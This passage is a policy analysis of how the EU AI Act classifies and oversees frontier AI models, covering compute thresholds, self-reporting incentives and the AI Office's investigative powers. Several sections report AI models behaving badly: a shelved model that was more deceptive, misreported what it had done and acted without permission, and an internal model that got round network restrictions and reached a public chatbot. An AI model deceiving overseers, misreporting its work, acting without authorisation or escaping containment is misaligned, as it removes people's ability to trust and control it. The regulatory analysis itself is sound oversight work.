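It is also unclear whether a developer's distilled model is legally separate from its parent. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, the distilled model might share its parent's classification, but the rule on parent compute would have little purpose if every distilled model did. A company that distils a competitor's model is a different provider, so the lifecycle rule does not let the Commission extend the parent's classification to that company's model.

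#### Modified models

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks for a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example, that threshold is 6 × 10^24 operations. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

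A modifier that doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train, and can't estimate it, uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The threshold for modifying the same model therefore depends on what the modifier knows. If the original took 10^26 operations, a company that knows this can use ten times as much compute before it becomes a provider as a company that doesn't.

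The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute. Modifications that use much less can still matter, since a company can connect a model to new tools with hardly any further training. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still find such a change significant, but it would first have to learn about it.

As the previous section explained, the original developer's own updates never produce a new model. The Commission therefore concludes, in its answers to frequent questions, that a product released now under a new name may legally be a model that was on the market before August 2025, in which case its provider has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges that telling an updated older model from a new one may require technical details that are not public.

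#### An ageing threshold

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, and better hardware makes large amounts of compute cheaper. The threshold therefore becomes less accurate, because capable models can stay below it and models well behind the frontier cross it. In spring 2025, the Commission wrote that a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. A year later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

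The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, and no change seems to have followed. The amendments of July 2026 brought new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools as well as the delay for high-risk systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). There are no marked amendments to Article 52 in the Commission's consolidated text.

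The Commission has at least looked into alternatives. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of outside experts on the question from September 2024 to June 2025. JRC (2025) presents their six reports as background to the Commission's guidelines. One report covers compute thresholds, and another covers a framework for categorising general-purpose models. The Commission kept compute as its main test in the guidelines, even for the wider class of general-purpose models, but left open using benchmarks later.

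Raising the threshold would spare developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would also leave a larger number of efficient and distilled models below it. The Commission has to act itself to bring those models into the class.

### When the Commission designates a model

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It can designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined. The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to designate a model that never reached the compute threshold. In that case, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision.

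Annex XIII lists seven criteria, and the Commission could assess most of them at least partly before release:

| Criterion | When the Commission could assess it |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | Before training, from the design |
| Quality or size of the training data | Size before training; quality once the developer has prepared the data |
| Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Before training as an estimate; afterwards as a total |
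| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Before training, from the design |
| Benchmarks and other evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Once a version runs; the tools may change after release |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | After release |
| Number of registered end users | After release |

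The criteria the Commission could assess earliest describe what goes into a model. They help little with a distilled model, which may look unremarkable on weights, data and compute. To classify such a model, the Commission would have to rely on evaluations, so it would need either the developer's results or access to a working version. After release, the Commission can also use the criteria about users to classify a less capable model that reaches many people.

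A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. It needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. General progress in frontier models might be one, since a model that was exceptional when it was designated can become ordinary within months. Article 52 provides this route only for designated models, so a developer that reported its own model has to rely on the Commission's willingness to look at new information.

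Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secret protection. As of early December 2026, no such list appears to be public, and there is no public record of the Commission designating a model against its developer's will. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the Commission's first formal requests to providers, which concerned whether they were meeting their duties on safety, security, copyright and training data.

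Without a list, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer reported a model, successfully argued for an exception or never contacted the Commission. Even an otherwise complete list might omit unreleased models, because competitors could learn from the entry alone that a new model was coming.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice send

Developers have more to report once a model is classified. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to provide two main documents.

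The safety and security framework describes how a company assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. The company defines risk tiers, based at least partly on capabilities, and explains what safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with the assumptions behind it. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

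These forecasts extend further into the future than any other part of the Code, since they can cover models that the company has not begun to train. They are less useful for classification because each company draws up its own tiers. One company's second tier may not correspond to another's, and neither has to match the legal definition of high-impact capabilities.

The model report describes a particular model's architecture, capabilities and training, how the company uses it or expects others to, its evaluation results, and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes reports from any external evaluators. The AI Office must receive it by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version without delay.

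In the earlier example, a developer that notifies the Commission on the first day of training must confirm its framework by day 28. Training ends on day 90. If post-training and testing take another three months, the model report is due around day 180. The AI Office would therefore know of the model and its approximate compute about six months before the Code entitles it to a full account of what the model can do.

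This timing matters more for a capable model below the threshold than for a model above it, which is in the class whatever the report contains. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's page on the Code. A company whose models are all below the threshold therefore doesn't have to send the AI Office a framework, a forecast or a model report, so the Commission gets no evidence through the Code for deciding whether to designate one of them.

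Providers that haven't signed the Code must show by other means that they comply. The Commission expects them to report their measures to the AI Office and suggests that they compare those measures with the Code's, point by point. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" with the AI Office during training, whether or not a provider has signed. A developer could share test results in those talks, months before its model report is due, but the Code sets no deadline for sharing them.

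## Can a regulator rely on what developers report about themselves?

Many regulators start from what companies report about themselves. Online platforms count their own users for the European Commission, and aircraft makers certify much of their own engineering. These arrangements can work when a false report is likely to hurt the company more than an honest one, and when someone can tell the difference. Both conditions are hard to meet for an unreleased AI model.

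### The case for self-designation

The argument for starting with the developer's own report has four premises:

1. The developer knows its training compute and test results better than anyone else.
2. The criterion for classification is measurable, so a report is either right or wrong.
3. The regulator can punish false reports.
4. Outsiders can check part of what the developer reports.

If all four are true, the regulator gets the best available information at little cost and doesn't have to assume anyone is honest. A report also puts the company on record, so an employee who knows the figure is wrong has a document to point to, and the company can't later claim it never looked into the question.

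Developers know their own compute best, but even they find their models' capabilities harder to assess. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By the time it released the model four weeks later, as GPT-6 Astra, it had decided that the model did reach the "Critical" level of its own risk framework, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a regulator had asked in early August whether the model had reached that level, OpenAI could not have given a definite answer, even if it answered honestly.

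Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. So the developer may know more about the model than anyone else and still not know whether it is reliable.

Compute can be measured, at least to within the 30 percent margin the Commission allows, but there is no agreed measure of capability, and the Commission has been slow to supply one. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document from February that listed the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the rules the Commission had de-prioritised.

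Developers therefore decide how to score their tests. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted each refusal as a success because it assumed the model could do the task. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70 percent under OpenAI's rule and 30 percent if refusals count as failures. OpenAI chose the more cautious rule and disclosed it, but another developer could choose the other without reporting anything false.

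This also limits what a regulator can punish. The Commission could fine a company for reporting a false compute total, but it would struggle to fine one for using a defensible scoring rule. And if the company has never released the model, it can dispute whether it had to report.

Before release, outside checks are the weakest part of the argument. Only the developer's staff, any testers it has invited and perhaps the cloud company that rents it chips have anything to check. The cloud company knows how many chips the developer has booked, but it may not know whether they are being used to train one large model or twenty small ones.

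Marketing gives developers some reason to report honestly. A developer about to advertise its model as the best in the world can't easily tell the Commission that the model is unremarkable. A developer that plans to keep the model for its own staff doesn't have this incentive.

### How large a fine has to be

Let G be what a developer gains by not reporting a model, p the chance that the regulator finds out and imposes a penalty, and F the size of that penalty. A developer that cares only about money does better by not reporting when

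G > p × F

To deter a company from staying silent, the chance of detection has to be higher than G/F, where G is what the company gains by silence and F is the fine. Under the AI Act, F is at most €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it would gain €60 million by staying silent, the chance of detection has to exceed 10 percent, assuming the regulator imposes the maximum fine.

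A company of that size could plausibly gain €60 million by not reporting, since it earns that much in about 26 hours. If the extra duties would delay a launch by even a few days, it could gain more.

The €600 million is also the maximum fine. If the company expects to be fined a tenth of that, F falls to €60 million, and even if detection were certain, the fine would only cancel out the gain.

Fines deter least where a developer has little revenue. The 3 percent rule takes over only above a turnover of €500 million, so every company below that faces the same €15 million maximum:

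| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter a €12 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 80% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 80% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 20% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 2% |

A well-funded start-up still training its first model may have no turnover, even if it is spending hundreds of millions on development. No fine under this rule could deter it from concealing information if doing so were worth more than €15 million.

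The chance of detection depends partly on staff. The AI Office had 145 people in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed hiring another 38. Detection depends even more on what the developer plans to do with the model. A company that plans to sell a model can't hide it forever, so it would be tempted to report late instead. The Commission would almost certainly find out at launch, but it would probably treat a notice three months late as a minor breach. A developer that keeps its model in-house could avoid detection for as long as its staff stay quiet.

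### When the regulator can neither investigate nor fine

If the regulator has no power to fine, F is zero, and the threat of a fine cannot outweigh even a small gain from silence, however likely it is that someone finds out. The developer can still lose customers, staff or investors. If R stands for those losses, the developer does better by not reporting when G > p × (F + R).

Public procurement can make R quite large. Suppose a developer sells €200 million of services a year to governments, all of which would drop a supplier they caught concealing a model. Even without a fine, a detection chance above 30 percent would deter the company from concealing a model to gain €60 million. Governments could get some of the effect of a fine by requiring truthful reporting in their contracts. But a buyer normally asks about the model it is buying and has little reason to ask about one that isn't for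 sale.

Whistleblowers make detection more likely. The European Commission announced in July 2026 that the AI Office has a secure reporting tool for people who work with model providers, a complaint form for the public, and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. Before release, only the tool for insiders is much use, because the public and the downstream companies have never seen the model. Even an insider may not know enough, since an engineer can easily know that a training run passed 10^25 operations without knowing whether the legal department reported it.

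Reputation can encourage developers to report honestly only if customers can tell which ones do. Without a public list of classified models, customers can't tell, so honest developers get no credit.

### The year without enforcement powers

For a year from August 2025, developers had duties that the AI Office could not yet enforce. That year is an imperfect test of self-reporting because developers knew when enforcement would start. A company still in breach on that date risked a fine, so F was never quite zero in its calculations.

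Most of the large Western developers signed the Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list. Signing is public, so concern for reputation could affect it, and a signature is poor evidence of whether a company later sent the notifications it owed.

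The number of notifications the Commission received, and the models they covered, are not public. OpenAI's failure to report the escape of May 2026 is a discouraging sign, but that failure concerned incident reporting, and a company might well be either more careful or less careful about classification.

The best public evidence concerns a different duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training data, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab, part of Trinity College Dublin, have been searching for these summaries and grading them:

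| Date | Summaries found | Models that seemed to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The January figure comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that only four providers had published summaries by March, all for small or open-source models. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) suggests that these companies were exploiting the gap between the duty and the power to enforce it.

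The later figures support that suggestion. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries in the week enforcement began, only one of them from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* also listed summaries from Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Meta. None of these companies had signed the Code, so the prospect of fines is a more likely explanation than goodwill.

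But the proportion of models with a summary hardly changed, from about two-thirds in August (39 of 59) to slightly less in December (80 of 126). These figures are rough, because one summary can cover several models and the researchers call their list of models without summaries preliminary. Signing the Code did not guarantee publication, since Google, a signatory, accounts for 14 of the 46 models on that list in December.

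The summaries that do exist are often thin, which a regulator would miss if it only counted them. In August the average grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without stating which version they had used. None listed the websites it had crawled, although the official template asks for them.

A missing summary doesn't prove a breach either. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary might cover both models if Sol is built on Luna, but outsiders don't know whether it is.

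These summaries are an uncertain guide to how companies handled classification. Companies may well have been better at notifying the Commission than at publishing summaries, because a training-data summary can invite copyright lawsuits, while a private estimate of compute has almost no downside for a developer. On the other hand, companies that failed to publish a summary had even less to fear from failing to notify, since anyone can notice a missing summary but only the Commission can notice a missing notification.

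Some companies seem to have ignored the AI Office. Some of the formal requests it sent in August 2026 went to companies that had neither published a summary nor joined its informal talks. Mondaq puts this group at more than 30. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the questions on copyright and training data went to about 20 companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision that year as "very cooperative", but Mätzler's firm acts as a legal representative for providers, and companies that hire one have already decided to take the Act seriously.

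### Platforms that count their own users

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. The strictest tier of rules begins at 45 million users, so platforms have a reason to report low numbers, but the European Commission does not have to accept them. In December 2023 it put Pornhub in that tier after its own investigation, although the site had reported only about 33 million users.

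Zalando, a German online shop, challenged its designation in court. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count because the law covers other sellers' offers on the site, not Zalando's own sales. It had based its estimate on the value of the goods those sellers sold and could not show which visitors had seen their offers. The General Court therefore ruled in September 2025 that the Commission could count all 83 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). Zalando said it would appeal, as Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge* reports.

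The ruling gives companies a reason to keep good records, because the regulator can count any gap in them against the company. The same approach could work for compute, so that a developer that couldn't show how much of its chip use went into a particular model would have to count all of it. But the Commission could use this approach with Zalando only because the shop was already open and had a known number of visitors. With an unreleased model, the Commission may have no total to start from.

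The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, has a procedure closer to the AI Act's. A company must notify the Commission within two months of passing certain thresholds for size and users, and may then argue that it should not count as a "gatekeeper". If it neither notifies nor answers the Commission's questions, the Commission can designate it as a gatekeeper using whatever information is available.

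Apple tried to avoid designation for its Safari browser by arguing that Safari was three browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version was large enough to qualify. The Commission rejected this and cited Apple's advertising slogan, "Same Safari. Different device." An AI developer could make a similar argument about versions of a model. Before release, there would be no advertising to show how the versions were related, so the Commission would need other evidence.

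The Commission also used the Digital Markets Act to designate Apple's tablet software in 2024, even though it had fewer end users than the threshold. It could do so because the software had eleven times as many business users as the law required and its customers were locked in. The Commission drew this information from a market that had existed for years.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation is different because the regulator has full powers before a new airliner can carry passengers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must first certify the aircraft. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises selected Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. But it can take back any part of that work, send its own engineers and test pilots, and refuse the certificate.

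Those powers failed with the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. Boeing had added a program called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about the change, though a jury acquitted one of the two in 2022. The FAA officials left MCAS out of their training report. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

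An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The FAA's right to inspect was of little use because its officials didn't know there was something new to inspect. Data from crashed aircraft finally exposed the problem.

AI developers could easily leave a regulator with an outdated picture of a model without misleading anyone. A company can report a model's compute before training starts and then make the model far more capable in post-training. The original report would still be accurate, but it would describe a weaker model than the finished one.

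The case also shows a limit of the deterrence formula, which is that a penalty deters people only to the extent that they expect to face it. Boeing paid a criminal fine of about $244 million, and the grounding of its aircraft cost it roughly $20 billion. Those sums would have deterred anyone who thought a crash was likely, but presumably the people who misled the FAA did not think so.

Congress changed the law in 2020 to require manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and to require the FAA to review new safety-critical features before it delegates work on them. The FAA can insist on disclosure because it can withhold a certificate, which the AI Office cannot do.

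### When OpenAI shelved its own model

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, says the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision.

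This is fairly good evidence that a developer can judge its own model harshly. The news came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a product. The model was also better in some ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was less inclined to slack off on difficult tasks, and that the company had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Three days earlier, OpenAI also disclosed that a different internal model had got round its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot.

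The decision is weaker evidence that a regulator could rely on such judgements, because OpenAI ran the tests and decided what counted as a pass. The public also hears when a company shelves a model, but would probably not hear if a company found similar problems and released the model anyway.

The tests also measured the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, so the results would have done little to help the Commission classify it.

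A company can also keep using a model after cancelling its launch. If GPT-6.1 Astra came from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra, as their names suggest, the Act would cover it under the Commission's lifecycle rule even if only OpenAI's staff ever used it.

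## What can the EU's AI Office demand, and what has it demanded so far?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test models, request changes and impose fines. It therefore no longer has to rely on what developers choose to report. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence designed to escalate. The Commission would learn most about a model's class from testing, but that is also the hardest power to use when the class is in doubt.

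### Documents and answers

*Article 91* (European Commission edition) allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation the Act already requires it to keep, and for additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider "shall supply" the information. Its lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

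Any request the Commission makes must help it check compliance. If it suspects that a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, it can ask for the compute figure to find out whether the provider should have notified it. The Commission does not expect notification for models below that threshold, so it is less clear which duty a request for their test results would help it check.

The AI Office can still ask for the technical documentation that every provider must keep. Under Annex XI of the Act, this includes the number of weights and the training compute, but only providers of systemic-risk models have to include evaluation results. The standard documents therefore omit the most important evidence about a model that might match the frontier with little compute, which is how it performs in evaluations.

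### Testing a model

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this to assess a provider's compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient", or to investigate the systemic risks of models in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation and can request access to the model through an API, the interface other software uses to reach it, or through further technical means, including source code.

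Before requesting access, the Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. It may also hold a similar dialogue before a request for information or for corrective measures.

The Act does not define "insufficient". If the word covers only answers in which the provider held something back, a developer could prevent an evaluation by answering every question in full. A wider reading would also cover complete answers that leave the matter unsettled, which would let the Commission argue that documents alone cannot confirm results the company produced itself. The wider reading makes more sense, since the Commission can already fine a provider for an incomplete answer. On either reading, the Commission has to make a formal request first, because documents that a company volunteers are not information gathered under Article 91.

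### Corrective measures and fines

Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition, the Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

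A provider of a systemic-risk model can instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make those binding and close the matter.

The compliance item omits Article 52, on notification, and Article 55, on the extra duties for systemic-risk models. If a developer fails to report a model, the Commission would have to designate the model itself or fine the developer. The only condition on the power to restrict a model is the general one that a measure be "necessary and appropriate".

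Ignoring one of these requests can lead to a fine. *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition sets the same maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer properly, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for unanswered requests and refused access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Those figures match the maximum in Article 99 for false information about AI systems. Christoph puts 3 percent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

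To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and let the provider respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in other EU laws grow with each day of delay, but it authorises only fines. A developer that refuses access therefore faces no daily charge, although the Commission considers how long the breach lasted when it sets the fine.

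### How deep the access can go

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of secondary rules that the European Commission adopted on 20 July, contains the details. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under these rules, the Commission may request access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. It may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with it. Access can include everything the provider's employees can reach, and the regulation doesn't limit it to that. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a provider can't grant access but make the model too slow to test.

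When a model refuses a dangerous task, compute figures and ordinary prompts may not show whether it could do the task. Access to the weights would help, because a tester could train the model to stop refusing and then try again.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could record its access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the testers' prompts would learn what they suspected and could train later versions to do well on the same tests. But companies also use logs to detect intruders and thieves, so switching them off while outsiders have access to the weights creates a security risk. Outside testers also make mistakes. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026) traces Anthropic's summer incidents to a misconfiguration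 at its testing partner, Irregular.

The Commission can find experts through an open call or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. In judging experts' independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts do not automatically disqualify them. An outright ban would make experts hard to find, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with developers, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

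### Can the Commission keep a model off the market while it investigates?

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation goes further than Articles 91 to 93. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

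It is doubtful whether the Commission could give itself this power. It adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which require it to set out arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine, but neither mentions interim measures. Article 93 covers restrictions on a model but does not authorise any implementing rules. The Court of Justice has held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it, and the power to stop a product launch before establishing a breach looks like more than a detail. Lawmakers wrote the Commission's interim powers under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act into the laws themselves.

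The Commission can point to a 1980 case brought by the retailer Camera Care, in which the Court accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. Without them, a final decision might have come too late to be effective. The Court later added that interim measures must not go beyond what the final decision could order.

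Proceedings under Article 101 can end only in a fine, so on a narrow view an interim ban goes beyond what they could produce. On a broader view, the ban imposes early a restriction that the Commission could request under Article 93. The broader view is probably the Commission's best argument, though it would be stronger if the regulation cited Article 93 as a legal basis. Lawyers seem to have published little on the question, and there is no public record of the Commission using the power.

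Even a valid order might be hard to enforce. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. The Commission would have to treat the order as an Article 93 request or fine the provider for the underlying breach.

This is still the power whose wording best fits an unreleased model, since the Commission can prevent a launch only before it happens. A developer about to release a model that it should have reported months earlier would be an obvious target. The Commission would need some evidence of the breach by then and could not use the power just because a model's capabilities were unknown.

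### When the model's class is the question

The systemic-risk route in Article 92 covers only "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Commission could use an evaluation to decide whether a model belongs in that class, but this route lets it evaluate only models that already belong.

The circularity matters little above 10^25 operations, because the law presumes that such a model is in the class and the developer has to argue otherwise. If the developer's compute figure is in doubt, the Commission can ask for the records and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model to check compliance.

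The problem is serious for models below the threshold. The distilled model described earlier used about half the threshold compute. If an employee told the AI Office that it performed as well as the best models on the market, the Commission could claim to be checking whether the company had broken its duty to notify, since membership of the class depends on capabilities. But the company would certainly quote in court the Commission's statement that it expects no such notification.

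#### Using an alert

A qualified alert from the scientific panel is a more promising route. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then use its powers over models "for the purpose of assessing the matter". When the alert is about whether a model belongs in the class, those words seem to allow the Commission to test the model.

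A provider would object that Article 92 has its own conditions and mentions only alerts about concrete risks. On that view, an alert about classification lets the Commission use each power only where that power's usual conditions are met. The Commission could reply that it can already do that without an alert, so the provision would add nothing on the provider's reading. A court might well prefer the Commission's reading, because courts generally try to give every provision some effect. But the panel would first need enough information to suspect that the model belonged in the class, and it has limited means of getting that information.

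#### Designating first and testing afterwards

The Commission could also designate the model under Annex XIII, using whatever it knows about the model's size, training data and types of output. Designation would put the model in the systemic-risk class, so the Commission could then evaluate it under the systemic-risk route. If the evaluation showed that the model was unremarkable, the Commission could withdraw the designation.

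The Commission would impose the Act's heaviest duties before it had what it considered enough evidence to settle the question, and the provider could ask a court to annul the decision for that reason. This route is easier to defend if the Commission already has strong evidence from elsewhere, such as published benchmark results, but such evidence seldom exists for an unreleased model.

### Premises and staff

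The Act gives the Commission the right to interview AI company staff when it investigates an AI system, but not when it investigates a model. When enforcement began, AP reported that the Commission "reserves the right to interview AI company staff during investigations", which is true only of investigations into systems.

The difference comes from the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that EU lawmakers adopted in July 2026. It added *Article 75a* (as published by the Future of Life Institute), which gives the AI Office wide powers of inspection, but only over AI systems that the Office supervises itself. These are mainly systems built by the same company as the underlying model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Recital 33, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, also justifies the new powers by the Office's role in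 supervising AI systems. Mondaq likewise describes interviews and inspections as powers over systems.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems the Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Provider must answer | Provider may ignore a simple request but not a formal decision |
| Technical access | Yes, including source code | Yes |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Recorded questioning of staff | No | Yes, during an inspection |
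| Sealing offices and records | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order to preserve documents | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for false information | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |

When the Office investigates a model, it can talk to the company's engineers only if the company agrees, for instance in a structured dialogue. The Office also can't order a developer to keep test results from early versions of a model in case they are needed later. This could matter as much, because a developer tests many versions before release.

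The Office might learn about a model by inspecting a system built on it. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT, which is an AI system, and the model inside it, so the Office could inspect the company's European premises over a suspected breach involving ChatGPT. Under Article 75a, the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but these include the rules on models. It might therefore be able to use evidence about GPT-6 from a ChatGPT inspection in a case about the model.

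This has limits. The inspection must concern the system, and a company would challenge one that looked like a pretext. An unreleased model may not be part of any system that the Office supervises. The Office can enter premises only in the Union, and many leading developers keep their research staff and records in California.

### Can the Office test a model before release?

The day after enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". The claim has some basis, because Article 92 does not expressly require a model to be on the market. But the power depends on whether the Act covers the unreleased model, which is disputed.

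The claim is most convincing for a new version of a model already on the EU market, because the Commission treats the two as the same model. For a model with its own pre-training run, the Commission would first have to show that the model is within scope.

The Act also has no provision for routine inspections, although Stan's wording suggests one. To evaluate a model, the Office has to learn that it exists, consult the Board and meet one of the two conditions in Article 92. In most cases it must also send a request for information and wait for the answer. A company that was ready to launch could release the model in the meantime, unless the Commission used its untested interim powers.

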